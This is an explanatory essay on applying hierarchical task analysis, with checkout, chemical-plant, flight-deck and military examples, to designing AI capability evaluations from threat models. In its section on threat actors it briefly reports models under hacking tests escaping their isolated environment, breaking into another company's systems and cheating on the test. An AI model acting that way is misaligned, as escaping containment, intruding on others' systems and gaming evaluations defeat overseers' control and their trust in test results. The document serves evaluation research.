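# Using hierarchical task analysis to build AI evaluations from threat models

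## Threat models, capability evaluations and hierarchical task analysis

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or can help a person do, under stated conditions. AI companies and governments run these tests before a model's release, and some of the tests concern grave harms such as a biological attack or a large cyberattack. Evaluators cannot test for these harms by causing them, so they often begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, with what resources, by what route and to what effect. They then break the route into smaller tasks and test the AI system on those.

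Researchers who study human work have been breaking tasks into pieces for much longer. One of their most widely used methods is hierarchical task analysis (HTA), which divides a goal into subgoals and sets rules for when to pursue each one. Psychologists at the University of Hull developed it in the 1960s to train operators for steel and petrochemical plants. *Hierarchical task analysis* (Stanton, 2006) describes how ergonomists have since used it to design interfaces, predict errors and assess workload. AI evaluators do much the same thing when they break a threat into parts, though they may not call it HTA.

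### What a benchmark score leaves open

The most familiar kind of capability evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with one scoring rule for every model. Companies and governments base major release decisions partly on benchmarks and similar tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Benchmark scores make it easy to compare models, at least until the best models all come near full marks and the benchmark is "saturated", but the scores are much harder to use as evidence of danger.

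Part of the trouble is validity, or whether a result is true of what the tester wants to describe. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score can mislead when the task is only weakly linked to the ability it is meant to measure, which is a problem of construct validity. External validity is whether a result that is sound under test conditions also holds outside them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers both in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers issued jointly by nine countries and the European Union. The guide tells evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose a test. When a benchmark measures only something related to what they want to assess, it tells them to use threat models and subject experts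 to justify the connection.

Even if a benchmark passes on both counts and a model knows as much about a dangerous field as a specialist, the model may not put anyone in more danger. In August 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published a short explanation of why in the second part of *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. In it, Carter Musheno argues that a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm.

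Musheno uses a metaphor of ladders and gates. The gate is the point past which a specified harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specified actor. Its height represents the difficulty of reaching that outcome, not its severity. The ladder represents the actor's resources, such as expertise, money, materials or access. Almost every actor starts with some rungs. A state or a criminal organisation already has much of its ladder, and an AI system may add some of the missing rungs. The same model can therefore help one actor a great deal and another hardly at all. A clear explanation of uranium enrichment barely helps a novice, who has no centrifuges or fissile material. A government with engineers and a civil nuclear industry is missing fewer rungs, and expert advice might be one of them.

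The actor can also be the model itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models being tested for hacking ability had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Musheno treats this as a case of models climbing much of the ladder on their own.

Musheno wants an evaluation of this kind to record, besides a score, the outcome and the threshold, the actor and what that actor already has, and the bottleneck (a step that takes much of the effort or stops most attempts) that the model removes or weakens. It should also record the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise, the human interventions and physical constraints that remain, and whether the same capability helps defenders. The tests should compare what novices, experts, organisations and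 states can accomplish with and without the model. For an individual, this comparison measures uplift, which is how much better the same person performs with an AI system than with other tools. Even a model with a high benchmark score provides no uplift to a novice who can get equally far with a search engine.

Musheno gives no unit for the distance between ladder and gate. A ladder is also a single line of rungs, whereas most projects have alternative routes, steps that run in parallel, and steps that fail and have to start again. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute at the American standards agency NIST, comes closer to a procedure. It asks developers to write down the threat actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the model's relevance to each task, and the harm itself. Often a model helps with only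 some of the tasks in the chain. One capability can also belong to several threat models, since a criminal gang and a nation state would use a system that finds security flaws in different ways. The draft advises developers to consult real data, case studies and expert opinion to find the chain. Unlike HTA, this advice includes no rule for how finely to divide the chain or for recording how the tasks fit together.

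### From motions to goals

John Annett, one of the psychologists who devised HTA, traces the method to a problem of the 1950s in his chapter *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (2003). Automation was taking over the physical part of industrial and military jobs, leaving people to monitor and control complex machinery. Analysts usually relied on motion study, which was half a century old and suited repetitive manual jobs. It was less suited to an operator watching a bank of dials, who hardly moves, because the part of the job most likely to go wrong is invisible.

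Another influence was a calculation from systems analysis, which treats the person and the machine as one system whose output strays from its target. If the errors of the parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up, the variance being the square of the typical error. If three parts have typical errors of 6, 2 and 1 units, the total variance is 36 + 4 + 1 = 41. Halving the largest error reduces the total to 14, while eliminating both of the others only reduces it to 36. It is therefore more effective to work down through goals and subgoals to find the largest source of error, and to concentrate on that. But the calculation assumes that errors are uncorrelated, and in human work they often are correlated. A tired operator, for example, does everything worse. Analysts use the term "dependence" for the degree to which success or failure on one step changes the chance of success on another.

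HTA begins with goals, whereas earlier methods began with a list of activities. In complex work, people reach the same goal by different routes on different days, so a list of actions without their purposes can mislead. Annett also insists that HTA is analysis, a search for the causes of failure and for remedies, and not just description. However, *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists among the method's disadvantages that it is "primarily descriptive instead of analytical".

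### Operations and plans at a supermarket checkout

The unit of HTA is the operation, which consists of a goal, the input that activates it, the action, and the feedback that shows success. When a cashier prices a tin of beans, the goal is the right price on the bill, the input is an unpriced tin in the cashier's hand, the action is passing the barcode over the reader, and the feedback is the price on the display. Annett thinks analysts commonly underestimate problems with feedback. For example, a cashier who never looks at the display will carry on past an item that failed to scan.

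Annett's main illustration is a whole checkout, borrowed from a 2001 book by the ergonomist A. Shepherd. Its main parts, slightly shortened, look like this:

| Goal | Suboperations | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Run the checkout | 1 set the till; 2 deal with customers' purchases; 3 complete till operations; 4 clean the conveyor; 5 refer to supervisor | 1 at the start of the shift; 2 when a customer arrives; 3 at the end of the shift; 4 after a spillage; 5 when a problem is beyond the cashier |
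| 2. Deal with purchases | 1 ready the till; 2 ask about help with packing; 3 get help; 4 bring goods to the till; 5 price items; 6 obtain payment | In order, with 3 only if the customer wants it; then the next customer |
| 2.5. Price items | 1 select an item; 2 establish how to price it; 3 enter the price; 4 establish the total | 1, 2, 3, repeated until no items remain; then 4 |
| 2.6. Obtain payment | 1 establish the method; 2 cash; 3 charge card; 4 credit card; 5 cheque | 1, then whichever of 2 to 5 the customer chooses; if authorisation fails, back to 1 |

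The right-hand column holds the plans. A plan specifies the order or conditions in which people carry out the suboperations. The most common kind is a fixed sequence, as when the cashier selects an item, works out how to price it and enters the price. Other plans involve a choice, as when the cashier handles payment differently depending on whether the customer offers cash or a cheque. Some plans call for parallel work, where the larger goal fails unless two operations go on at once. The checkout has no clear case of this, but Annett gives the example of an anti-submarine team on a warship, which has to keep scanning for new contacts while it classifies the ones it has already found. At any moment some goals are active and others are latent, such as cleaning the conveyor, which becomes active only when somebody breaks a jar.

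Following a plan also requires knowledge. Shepherd's plan for entering a price, which looks like a single action, contains three tests: whether the goods are loose, whether the barcode is missing and whether the barcode fails to read. The cashier has to know the rule and recognise which case has come up. A knowledge requirement is what a person or system must know to carry out an operation or follow a plan, and it is easy to forget the knowledge needed to follow the plan. A cashier could know how to perform all five kinds of pricing in Shepherd's diagram and still be slow and make mistakes because they didn't know which one to use.

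Even specialists make mistakes in plans. In the version that Annett prints, the plan for dealing with a customer has the words "if there is a spillage" before the step for obtaining payment. These words presumably belong to the plan one level up, and the table above omits them. Every box is correct, but a cashier who followed the plan literally would ask for payment only after a spillage. Beginners often leave plans out altogether, as Huddlestone and Stanton report in *New graphical and text-based notations for representing task decomposition hierarchies* (2016).

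Annett offers a logical check on any breakdown. The suboperations under a goal should be mutually exclusive, with no overlap, and exhaustive, together making up the whole goal. Shepherd's four ways of paying are mutually exclusive. They may have been exhaustive in 2001, but they leave out a customer who now pays by holding a phone to the reader. An evaluator who tests a model on a set of subtasks should check for both properties, because overlapping subtasks count one skill twice in the total, and a missing subtask leaves the model's performance on it unmeasured.

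Shepherd noted that some operations required training. The knowledge in the last column is not in the notes, but it is fairly easy to infer from them.

| Operation | Training need | Knowledge behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about help with packing | Some cashiers lack skill in asking customers | When and how to ask |
| Price items | Faster identification of goods without a barcode | What each product looks like, and its code or price |
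| Establish payment method | Telling types of card apart | The marks of each type, and the procedure it calls for |
| Take cash | Identifying forged notes and coins | What genuine money looks and feels like, and what to do with a suspect note |

Another note concerns calling the supervisor, who is not always at the desk. Teaching the cashier would not solve this problem, and Shepherd suggests reviewing the methods of communication instead.

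Experts cannot always supply this sort of knowledge on request. Annett recalls skilled operators who were unsure which cues they used to make an important decision. An experiment that blocked their sources of information one at a time showed that they had unknowingly relied on the sound of the machinery rather than the sight of the product. Researchers later developed a family of methods, called cognitive task analysis, to draw out the judgments and cues that experts use but may not report. In Annett's view, HTA anticipated the need for these methods through its plans.

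### When to stop dividing

An analyst can break any operation into smaller ones almost indefinitely, and so needs a stop rule to decide when the breakdown is detailed enough. HTA's general rule is to stop when the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of failure, which Annett writes as p × c, is acceptably low.

As an invented example, suppose a supermarket can tolerate an expected loss of 5p each time a cashier performs an operation. An experienced cashier mis-scans one barcode in 500, at a cost of £2, so the expected loss is 0.4p and the analyst doesn't break scanning down any further. The same cashier misprices one loose vegetable in ten, at a cost of £1.20, so the expected loss is 12p and the analyst has to continue. Accepting a forged £20 note is rarer, happening once in every 250 banknotes taken, but the expected loss is 8p, so this operation also needs a closer look. The analyst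 then divides pricing vegetables into recognising the vegetable and typing its code. If nine in ten pricing mistakes come from recognition and the rest from typing, the expected losses are 10.8p and 1.2p. The analyst can leave the typing alone and recommend training in recognising vegetables, or pictures on the till.

The stopping points depend on the cashier. A trainee on a first morning might mis-scan one barcode in twenty, for an expected loss of 10p, so an operation that previously needed no further analysis must be broken down into finding the barcode, turning it to the reader and waiting for the price to appear. Annett notes that performance depends on the operator as well as the system, so a training course for complete novices needs far more detail than a study of how experienced staff would cope with new equipment. For example, a cook can follow the instruction "marinate the meat"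 without further detail, but someone who does not know what "marinate" means cannot.

An analyst building a threat model has to specify the actor before deciding when to stop breaking down the task, because a step that a specialist performs without thinking may defeat a beginner. HTA's usual clients want the task to succeed and an evaluator of misuse wants it to fail, but both look for steps with a high chance of failure, because help would make the most difference there. Annett admits that analysts often have no data for p and c and have to estimate them.

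### The seven steps

Annett sets out the whole procedure as follows:

1. Decide the purpose of the analysis, for instance to design a system or to settle what a training course should contain.
2. Get the stakeholders (designers, managers, instructors, operators) to agree on the goals and on what would count as reaching them.
3. Choose sources of information, such as direct observation, expert interviews, manuals, accident data or simulations.
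4. Gather the data and draft a table or diagram, asking what might happen as well as what should.
5. Take the draft back to the stakeholders, and return to step 4 until the omissions and misreadings are gone.
6. Pick out the operations that matter for the purpose, such as those that fail the p × c test or need specialist knowledge.
7. Form hypotheses about what makes people fail at these operations and, if possible, test them.

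People judge methods like this by their reliability and validity, which depend on different steps. Reliability is whether different analysts or raters get the same result, and it depends mainly on the cross-checking in steps 3 and 5. Validity is whether the analysis is right, and it ultimately depends on step 7. For example, if the analysis attributes mispriced vegetables to poor recognition, someone has to count whether cashiers who get the pictures make fewer mistakes. Annett, one of the method's inventors, concedes that such results are "rarely, if ever, reported". An analysis can be exhaustive and accepted by all parties without anyone having tested it this way.

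### Three ways to test a cashier

Suppose the supermarket wants to know whether a trainee is ready. It could ask a knowledge question, such as which features a genuine banknote has. It could run a component test, which tests one subtask in isolation, by handing over thirty notes and asking the trainee to pick out the forgeries. Or it could run a whole-task test, which covers the complete workflow or a long connected stretch of it, by watching the trainee work a till through a busy Saturday.

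Knowledge questions are popular partly because they take little effort to produce. Shepherd (1992), in *Training Process Control Skills*, complained that industrial trainers overdid classroom knowledge because the content was easy to produce and administer, when skill comes from applying knowledge to practical problems. In AI testing, similarly, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that deciding to automate grading pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can readily score and away from what they wanted to know.

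A component test is closer to the real job, since the trainee has to do something. But a person sorting thirty notes at a table knows that some are forged and has nothing else to attend to. On Saturday the forged note arrives while the customer is talking, a card payment has just failed and the supervisor is away from the desk. Coping with that takes integration skill, the ability to order, combine, time and correct subtasks so that the whole task succeeds. In Shepherd's diagram this skill belongs to the plans, not to any of the boxes, and a set of component tests can leave the plans entirely untested. Shepherd approved of training devices that let people practise part of a task, but held that the last stage of learning needs a realistic setting and that full simulation is most useful at that stage.

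Whole-task tests are expensive, and for some tasks they can't be run at all. Testers usually substitute a proxy task that is safer or cheaper. A supermarket, for example, can test a cashier with play money and actors. For misuse of AI, the U.S. AI Safety Institute describes tests that replace the dangerous task with a harmless one that requires the same capabilities. Its draft also allows evaluators to test single steps, on the grounds that weak performance on a subtask can be a strong sign that a model will do badly on the full task. That is reasonable if the model can't work around the step. A cashier who can't tell a turnip from a swede, for example, can still complete the sale by asking the customer.

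Good results on the parts are harder to interpret. The trainee may pass every component test and still fail to cope with the queue. Multiplying the pass rates gives the chance of completing the whole task only under strong assumptions about dependence between the parts, a problem that analysts of nuclear control rooms have worked on for decades. People can also do better on the whole task than the separate scores suggest, because they notice and correct their mistakes. When a person and an AI system work together, there may be no clear way to divide the task between them. In that case, according to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, only testing them together gives a directly meaningful result.

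Trainers in industry, the armed forces, aviation and nuclear power ran into these difficulties long before anyone tested a language model, and AI evaluators have since met them with biological and cyber threats. In every case, as with the supermarket, the question is whether we can infer performance on the whole task from performance on its parts.

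## Industrial plants: do task analysts agree, and do their analyses predict errors?

HTA began in process plants, and engineers there still use it. British law requires something close to it at sites that could have a major accident, such as chemical works. These sites must identify the tasks on which safety depends, find where people could fail at them and look at what makes failure more likely. Henderson and Hunter (2018), in *Developments in Human Factors Critical Task Reviews (HFCTR)*, describe the usual procedure. A team that includes people who do the job breaks the task down, often with HTA. The team then asks how each step could go wrong, using prompts mostly derived from SHERPA (Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach), a method from the 1980s. Finally, it considers the conditions that make those failures more or less likely, such as poor light or a hard-to-read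 gauge.

### Two hours to cool a vessel

The Energy Institute's *Task analysis* (2011), a briefing note for industry, gives an example adapted from a real plant. A fire in a switch room could knock out the cooling of a pressure vessel. Operators would then have two hours to rig up a standby pump and run water to the vessel. If they failed, they would have to release its contents. The company wanted an automatic system but couldn't install one for some months. Until then, it hoped one operator could do the job.

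Nobody had done this task for real. The analysts wrote a basic procedure, set out the equipment on site and had a volunteer operator act it out. They also estimated how long one person would need for each step, rounding up to the nearest five minutes.

| Step | Minutes | Divided further? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the alarm | 0 | No |
| 2. Take readings | 5 | No |
| 3. Collect the hoses | 10 | No |
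| 4. Carry the hoses to the vessel | 20 | No |
| 5. Collect the pump and generator | 15 | No |
| 6. Take them to the vessel | 15 | No |
| 7. Connect the hoses to the pump and water supply | 15 | Into five |
| 8. Connect the hoses to the cooling circuit | 10 | Into two |
| 9. Start the generator | 5 | Into three |
| 10. Start the pump | 5 | No |
| 11. Monitor the plant | 10 | Into two |

The total is 110 minutes, which the team thought uncomfortably close to the 120-minute limit. They also found that the hoses were too heavy for one person to carry. They recommended lighter hoses, already attached to the pump, with a coupling that would open the water supply when the operator connected the hose. They expected these changes to save up to half an hour and let one operator do the job, though they still preferred two.

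The last column of the table is odd because the analysts left steps 1 to 6 undivided, expecting the operator to have no difficulty with them, yet step 4 involves the heavy hoses and takes the longest. By applying the stop rule, they left the most important step unexamined. They seem to have caught the problem only because they had real hoses and a real operator in front of them, and someone who drew the same tree at a desk would have had no reason to doubt step 4. HPOG's *What is Task Analysis*, an industry fact sheet, describes HTA as a way of organising what analysts collect when they walk and talk through a task, which seems about right here.

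According to Henderson and Hunter, plants typically review a procedure by sending it to individuals, who read it in a quiet moment, change a detail or two and approve it. When Henderson and Hunter later analysed such tasks with a team, they often found fundamental problems. Some plants stopped doing a task altogether because the discussion showed that it added little or introduced new risks. Both work for a consultancy that carries out these analyses, and they don't say how many tasks they looked at, so their claims rest more on experience than on measurement.

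They also prefer to analyse a whole activity rather than only its obviously critical step. Pipeline workers, for example, have to open the door of a "pig trap", the chamber where they retrieve a device that has travelled through the pipe. This is the dangerous step, but its safety depends on whether somebody has already isolated the trap and released the pressure. An analyst who studied only this step could find nothing wrong with how workers open the door.

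### Do analysts agree?

The obvious way to test reliability is to have several analysts work separately on the same task and then compare their diagrams. Annett admits that there is little direct evidence of this kind. Most of the existing evidence is about a related question, how well people carry out HTA.

Annett summarises a 1998 survey by Ainsworth and Marshall of 30 task analyses from the defence industry. Only half specified a stop rule, a third had no diagrams, and only a minority reported their recommendations and how these followed from the analysis. Without a stop rule, a reader can't tell whether the analyst left a step undivided because it was safe or because time ran out. Ainsworth and Marshall thought the most insightful analyses came from people with the most experience in human factors. But the 30 analyses covered different tasks, so the survey can't show whether two analysts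 would have agreed about the same task.

Consultants see similar variation in chemical plants. Human Reliability Associates' *Enhancing the Performance of Safety Critical Task Analysis* (2026) sorts it into five levels. At the quick end, the team works from the written procedure instead of doing its own task analysis, and considers only a few kinds of failure, such as leaving a step out. At the thorough end, the team considers every relevant failure at every step, walks through the whole task, and has staff rate the conditions that affect each failure. The consultants think the right level depends on the risk and on how closely the regulator is watching. They don't recommend the thorough end for everything, because clients might not want an analysis that takes months. They have also been uneasy about the work of some clients who did most of what the guidance asks, though they couldn't point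 to any single fault.

Patrick, Gregov and Halliday (2000), again in Annett's summary, taught a small group of students four main features of HTA, asked them to analyse either painting a door or making a cup of tea, and scored the analyses on 13 criteria. The students did poorly overall and were particularly weak at building an adequate hierarchy. Unfamiliarity with the task is unlikely to explain this, at least for making tea. A second experiment with better training produced better analyses, though these still had problems.

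*Skill components of task analysis* uses the same idea with three cooking tasks and three communication tasks. Its 36 novices, aged 18 to 28, analysed one task before training and five afterwards, and eight experienced analysts worked from the same task descriptions while thinking aloud. This design separates skill at analysis from knowledge of the job, which the defence survey could not do. The difficulty extends beyond students. *Task Analysis as a Cornerstone Technique for Human Reliability Analysis* (2017) reports that research by the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme, identified task analysis as one of the most challenging techniques for less experienced human reliability analysts.

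Annett's chapter probably credits one finding to the wrong source, though the finding itself may well be right. Annett describes nine engineering students who tried eleven methods on a car radio and took longest with HTA, and cites Stanton and Stevenage (1998). The source is probably a 1999 book by Stanton and Young, which later papers by Stanton's own group cite for the car radio. Those papers describe the 1998 study as a test of SHERPA's error predictions.

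This evidence supports the view that HTA is a craft that takes practice. It doesn't show how much two competent analysts would differ, and an AI evaluator who relies on one expert's breakdown of a threat has no published estimate to consult.

### How to score a prediction

Validity has had more direct tests. Several research groups have taken an HTA, asked people to predict from it which errors users would make, and then compared the predictions with errors that users really made. They count four things:

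- A hit is an error that the analyst predicted and that occurred.
- A miss is an error that occurred without the analyst predicting it.
- A false alarm is an error that the analyst predicted and that nobody observed.
- A correct rejection is a possible error that the analyst didn't predict and that nobody observed.

The hit rate is hits divided by hits plus misses, or the share of real errors that the analyst foresaw. The false alarm rate is false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct rejections. The researchers then combine the two into a sensitivity index:

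index = (hit rate + 1 − false alarm rate) ÷ 2

Suppose 78 errors are possible on some machine and nine of them occur. A student predicts six errors, four of which are among the nine. That makes 4 hits, 5 misses, 2 false alarms and 67 correct rejections. The hit rate is 4/9, or 0.44, and the false alarm rate is 2/69, or 0.03. The index is the average of the hit rate and one minus the false alarm rate, which is (0.44 + 0.97) ÷ 2, or about 0.71.

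The student who scored 0.71 is less than halfway from useless to perfect, because the index runs from 0 to 1 but only scores above 0.5 are useful. A student who hands in a blank page has a hit rate of 0 and a false alarm rate of 0, and scores 0.5. A student who predicts all 78 errors also scores 0.5. The student with 0.71 missed more than half of the errors that occurred.

### Buying a chocolate bar

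In *Validating TAFEI* (2005), Stanton and Baber tested their own method, Task Analysis For Error Identification. TAFEI starts with an HTA of what the user does and adds a diagram of the states the machine can be in, such as waiting for a coin. The analyst draws a grid of every move from one state to another and marks each as impossible, correct, or possible but wrong. The possible but wrong moves are the predicted errors.

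The researchers asked 72 students to predict the errors someone could make when buying a 24p Lion Bar from a vending machine with a 50p coin. All the students had two hours of teaching on human error. Half had another hour on TAFEI and received a finished HTA and state diagram, while the others relied on the general teaching. The researchers had secretly watched 75 purchases at the machine and interviewed the buyers to find out which errors happened.

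On average, the students who used TAFEI had 4.3 hits, 4.7 misses and 1.5 false alarms, and the others had 2.8, 6.2 and 1.8. The difference in hits was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. The hit rates were 48% and 31% if there were nine observed error types, as in the paper's tables and appendix, or 39% and 25% if there were 11, as in its text. Either way, the method helped, but a typical student who used it still missed about half of the errors.

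The TAFEI students repeated the exercise twice, at intervals of a week. Their average hits rose to 5.4 and stayed there, and the index went from 0.73 to 0.78 and then 0.79. The improvement is hard to interpret because they were analysing the same machine and had access to the observed errors after the first attempt. Even with that access, they missed an average of 3.6 of the nine errors.

Some errors were much easier to foresee than others. On their first attempt, 29 of the 36 TAFEI students predicted that buyers would forget their change, but only one predicted that a buyer would push the flap too early. Together the students predicted all nine errors, but nobody would have known beforehand to trust the one student who predicted the flap error.

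The reliability of students' scores, measured as the correlation between sessions, was 0.46 from the first session to the second and 0.67 from the second to the third. This measures whether the students who did well in one session also did well in the next. Students could replace their predictions with different but equally good ones without changing the correlation.

Stanton and Baber report that in an earlier experiment by Stanton and Stevenage, novices using SHERPA averaged 15.4 false alarms, ten times as many as with TAFEI. SHERPA lists up to ten types of error for each action, and novices tend to accept too many to be safe. Yet SHERPA's index was 0.73 to 0.76, almost the same as TAFEI's. With a false alarm rate of around 20%, the formula implies that SHERPA's users caught roughly two-thirds of the real errors, more than the TAFEI students did. The index doesn't show this difference,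 and which method is better depends on which kind of mistake matters more. Stanton and Baber worry that too many false alarms will ruin a method's credibility. For someone choosing which steps of a threat to test, a false alarm wastes a test, whereas a miss leaves a step untested.

### Landing an airliner

In *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, Harris, Stanton and colleagues applied SHERPA to an automatic landing at New Orleans in a modern airliner, a harder case than a vending machine, which has few states and one user. Eight graduate engineers, experts in neither aviation nor human factors, learned SHERPA and received photographs of the controls, a demonstration on a flight simulator and an HTA with about 22 subtasks. They classified each step as an action, a retrieval of information, a check, a selection or a communication. They then went through the errors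 that belong to that class, such as turning a knob the wrong way or turning the wrong knob, and noted the credible ones. They did the analysis twice, four weeks apart.

To find out which errors occur in practice, the researchers sent a questionnaire to pilots of the same aircraft type at three British airlines. It listed 70 items and asked whether they had ever made each error or knew of a colleague who had. The 46 pilots who replied in time reported 57 types of error. The most common was adjusting the heading knob when they meant to adjust the speed knob, which 78% said they had done themselves.

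The table compares the results with those from the vending machine. The single-analyst figures for the flight deck are averages of the eight engineers' second attempts. The untrained students' index comes from applying the formula to their average scores.

| Predictions | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending machine, no method | 2.8 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| Vending machine, TAFEI, first attempt | 4.3 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
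| Vending machine, TAFEI, third attempt | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.79 |
| Flight deck, SHERPA, single analysts | 67.5 | 36.5 | 60.4 | 0.71 |
| Flight deck, SHERPA, analysts pooled | 52 | 5 | 4 | about 0.9 |

Harris and colleagues call the pooled result of 0.9 exceptionally high, but it can't come from the same count as the row above it. They describe a pooled hit as an error that at least one analyst predicted. If pooling works like that, the pool should include every analyst's false alarms, yet each analyst alone had at least 27 and the pool has four. The totals don't match either, since the single analysts' hits and misses add up to 104 and the pool's to 57. The researchers presumably merged similar errors before they counted the pool. That may be sensible, but it means we can't treat the rise from 0.71 to 0.9 as the benefit of using eight analysts.

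The pilots' questionnaire also favours the method. The researchers took many of its items from the same HTA that the analysts used. They added others from observation flights and interviews and left space for comments, but errors outside the HTA were still less likely to be listed. An error also counted as real if just one pilot had heard of it. A "false alarm" is only an error that none of these 46 pilots reported, so other pilots may still make it.

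Individual analysts' scores are probably the better guide, and they vary a great deal. On the first attempt, one engineer had 38 hits and another had 83. Between the first and second attempts, one engineer's hits rose from 62 to 98 and false alarms rose from 76 to 116. The correlation between the two attempts was about 0.7, which the researchers call moderate. Salmon, Stanton and Walker (2003) warn in *Human Factors Design Methods Review* that when methods depend on lists of error types, different analysts often make different predictions for the same task, and the same analyst's predictions may change from one occasion to the next.

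Some of the same researchers then built a shorter list for aviation, the Human Error Template. It has 12 error types, including acting too early, acting too late and misreading information, and the analyst applies all of them to every step of the HTA. A step fails if an error is both likely and serious. *Predicting design-induced error in the cockpit* reports a trial in which 37 analysts predicted errors in a landing scenario. The template had more hits than SHERPA or either of two other methods, and a significantly higher index. In *Predicting pilot error*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2009) also pooled predictions from several analysts and several methods. The pooled predictions were better than those of the three older methods but not better than those of the template alone. Pooling seems to help when the individual methods are weak, but it also combines all the analysts' false alarms.

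These results have two limitations. First, inventors of TAFEI and of the template helped to test their own methods, and Neville Stanton is an author of every comparison in the last two sections, so the field would benefit from results by people with no stake in the methods. Second, the analysts in the vending machine and SHERPA studies started from a finished HTA. The studies show that people can use a good breakdown to foresee many errors, perhaps half to two-thirds of them when working alone. They don't test whether those people could have produced the breakdown, and the students' results on the cup-of-tea task suggest that many could not.

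### What experts leave out

Even a skilled analyst depends on what experts say, and experts aren't aware of everything they do. Annett's operator, for example, judged by the sound of the machinery without realising it. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education*, citing earlier research, says that clinical experts who teach recall only about 30% of the decisions and strategies that have become automatic for them. They fill the gaps with assumptions, which may be wrong.

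The 70% figure covers automatic decisions in clinical teaching, so it doesn't imply that experts in general leave out 70% of a task. It can also be no more accurate than the separate method used to find the missing decisions. But it makes sense that experts leave steps out, because practice makes steps automatic and automatic steps are hard to describe. This problem is likely to be worse with more expert informants.

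The usual remedy is cognitive task analysis, in which the analyst studies documents, watches people at work and interviews them in detail. Even an analyst who did all this might have missed the sound, which Annett's operator could not have reported in any interview.

People also leave things out on purpose when they describe their work. Human Reliability Associates give the example of a worker who tightens three bolts on a fitting when the procedure requires four. Few people will admit this in front of a manager, so the consultants promise not to blame anyone and ask about jobs where they suspect shortcuts, such as a long one in the cold and rain.

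Both kinds of omission make a list of knowledge requirements weak on what people can do but can't put into words. Someone who knows everything on the list may still fail at the task, and an evaluator who builds a test from the list will not learn why from the results.

### Routes that nobody has taken yet

Kim Vicente, an engineer who studied the control of process plants, raised a different objection in *Cognitive Work Analysis* (1999). Vicente compared task analysis to directions, which are quick to follow but stop being useful when a road is closed. A map takes more effort to read, but it lets the driver find another route. Vicente thought this mattered especially in process plants, because operators there must handle events that no designer foresaw and no procedure covers. Vicente therefore argued that analysts should describe the limits the plant itself imposes, such as its physical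 laws and the purposes of its equipment, and let operators decide how to act within them.

Annett's chapter contains a reply to Vicente, although it doesn't mention him. HTA begins with goals rather than actions, and its plans can allow for unusual events. On this view, an analysis that lists one fixed sequence of actions is a bad HTA.

A plan can hold any number of branches, but somebody has to think of each one. In the emergency cooling example, the published tree has no branch for a generator that won't start. The search for errors that follows an HTA might well find that problem, since it is a failure of a listed step. The search would be less likely to find a different way of cooling the vessel, because the analysts named the top goal "provide emergency cooling" and then described one way of providing it. If they had started with the higher goal of keeping the vessel from overheating,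 they would have had to consider alternatives. The flight deck study has the same limit by design, since its HTA covers a completely normal approach.

TAFEI partly provides a map, because its grid includes every move the machine allows, whether or not any user would plan it. But Stanton and Baber say it suits discrete, step-by-step tasks, and most published uses involve one person with one device. A chemical plant has far too many states for such a grid. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a later review, argues that the field should move beyond individual errors to the failure of whole systems. That is closer to Vicente's position than to extending the list of errors.

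A threat model built from past attacks has the same weakness. It describes the routes past attackers took, but a capable AI system may help an attacker by finding a different route.

### Do the remedies work?

All of these studies test whether predicted errors occur. None covers the last step of Annett's procedure, checking whether the recommendations work, which people hardly ever report.

The SHERPA analysis of the flight deck suggests better labels for the speed and heading knobs and more distance between them. It would not be hard to test those changes in a simulator by counting how often pilots still turn the wrong knob, but Harris and colleagues report only the predictions. The Energy Institute's team estimates how many minutes its lighter hoses should save but does not report timing the task again with them. In the chemical industry, Human Reliability Associates list regular audits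 of recommendations as a sign of good practice. Such an audit can show that a plant bought the new hoses, but it may not show whether workers now connect them in time.

The later TAFEI and Human Error Template studies answer part of Annett's complaint, because they compare predictions with evidence from outside the method, but such studies remain exceptions. Stanton (2016), in *On the reliability and validity of, and training in, ergonomics methods*, returned to an earlier challenge to the field to test its methods, looked through the books on ergonomics methods published since, and found "very little change".

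## Military jobs: testing a sample of tasks by hand and on paper

The American armed forces spent many millions of dollars testing their methods, while ergonomists did little to test theirs. From 1976 to 1980, a faulty formula inflated the lower marks on the military entrance exam, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), and about 250,000 people enlisted who would normally have failed. Congress wanted to know how well these recruits were doing their jobs, but nobody knew. The services had mostly checked the exam against training grades, which came largely from other written tests.

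In 1980 the Department of Defense began the Job Performance Measurement project to measure how well troops could do their jobs, leaving aside how hard they tried on an ordinary day. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991, edited by Wigdor and Green) describes how the services tested more than 15,000 troops in about 30 entry-level jobs. The benchmark was a hands-on test, in which an examiner watches someone carry out real tasks with real equipment. The researchers also tried cheaper substitutes, including written tests of job knowledge.

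### From a job to a list of tasks

The services already kept inventories of the tasks in each job. The Air Force's questionnaire for jet engine mechanics had 559 items about tasks, from inspecting oil seals to writing letters. The Marine Corps divided the infantry job into 13 "duty areas", and each duty area into tasks, subtasks and steps. The grenade launcher duty area had five tasks and 12 subtasks.

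This looks much like HTA, but an inventory has no plans above the task level, so it doesn't record when to do each task. Mayberry, who reported on the Marine Corps test in 1987, admitted that jobs don't easily divide into separate, independent units. Experts had to rework the infantry tasks into units of roughly equal size before anyone could sample from them.

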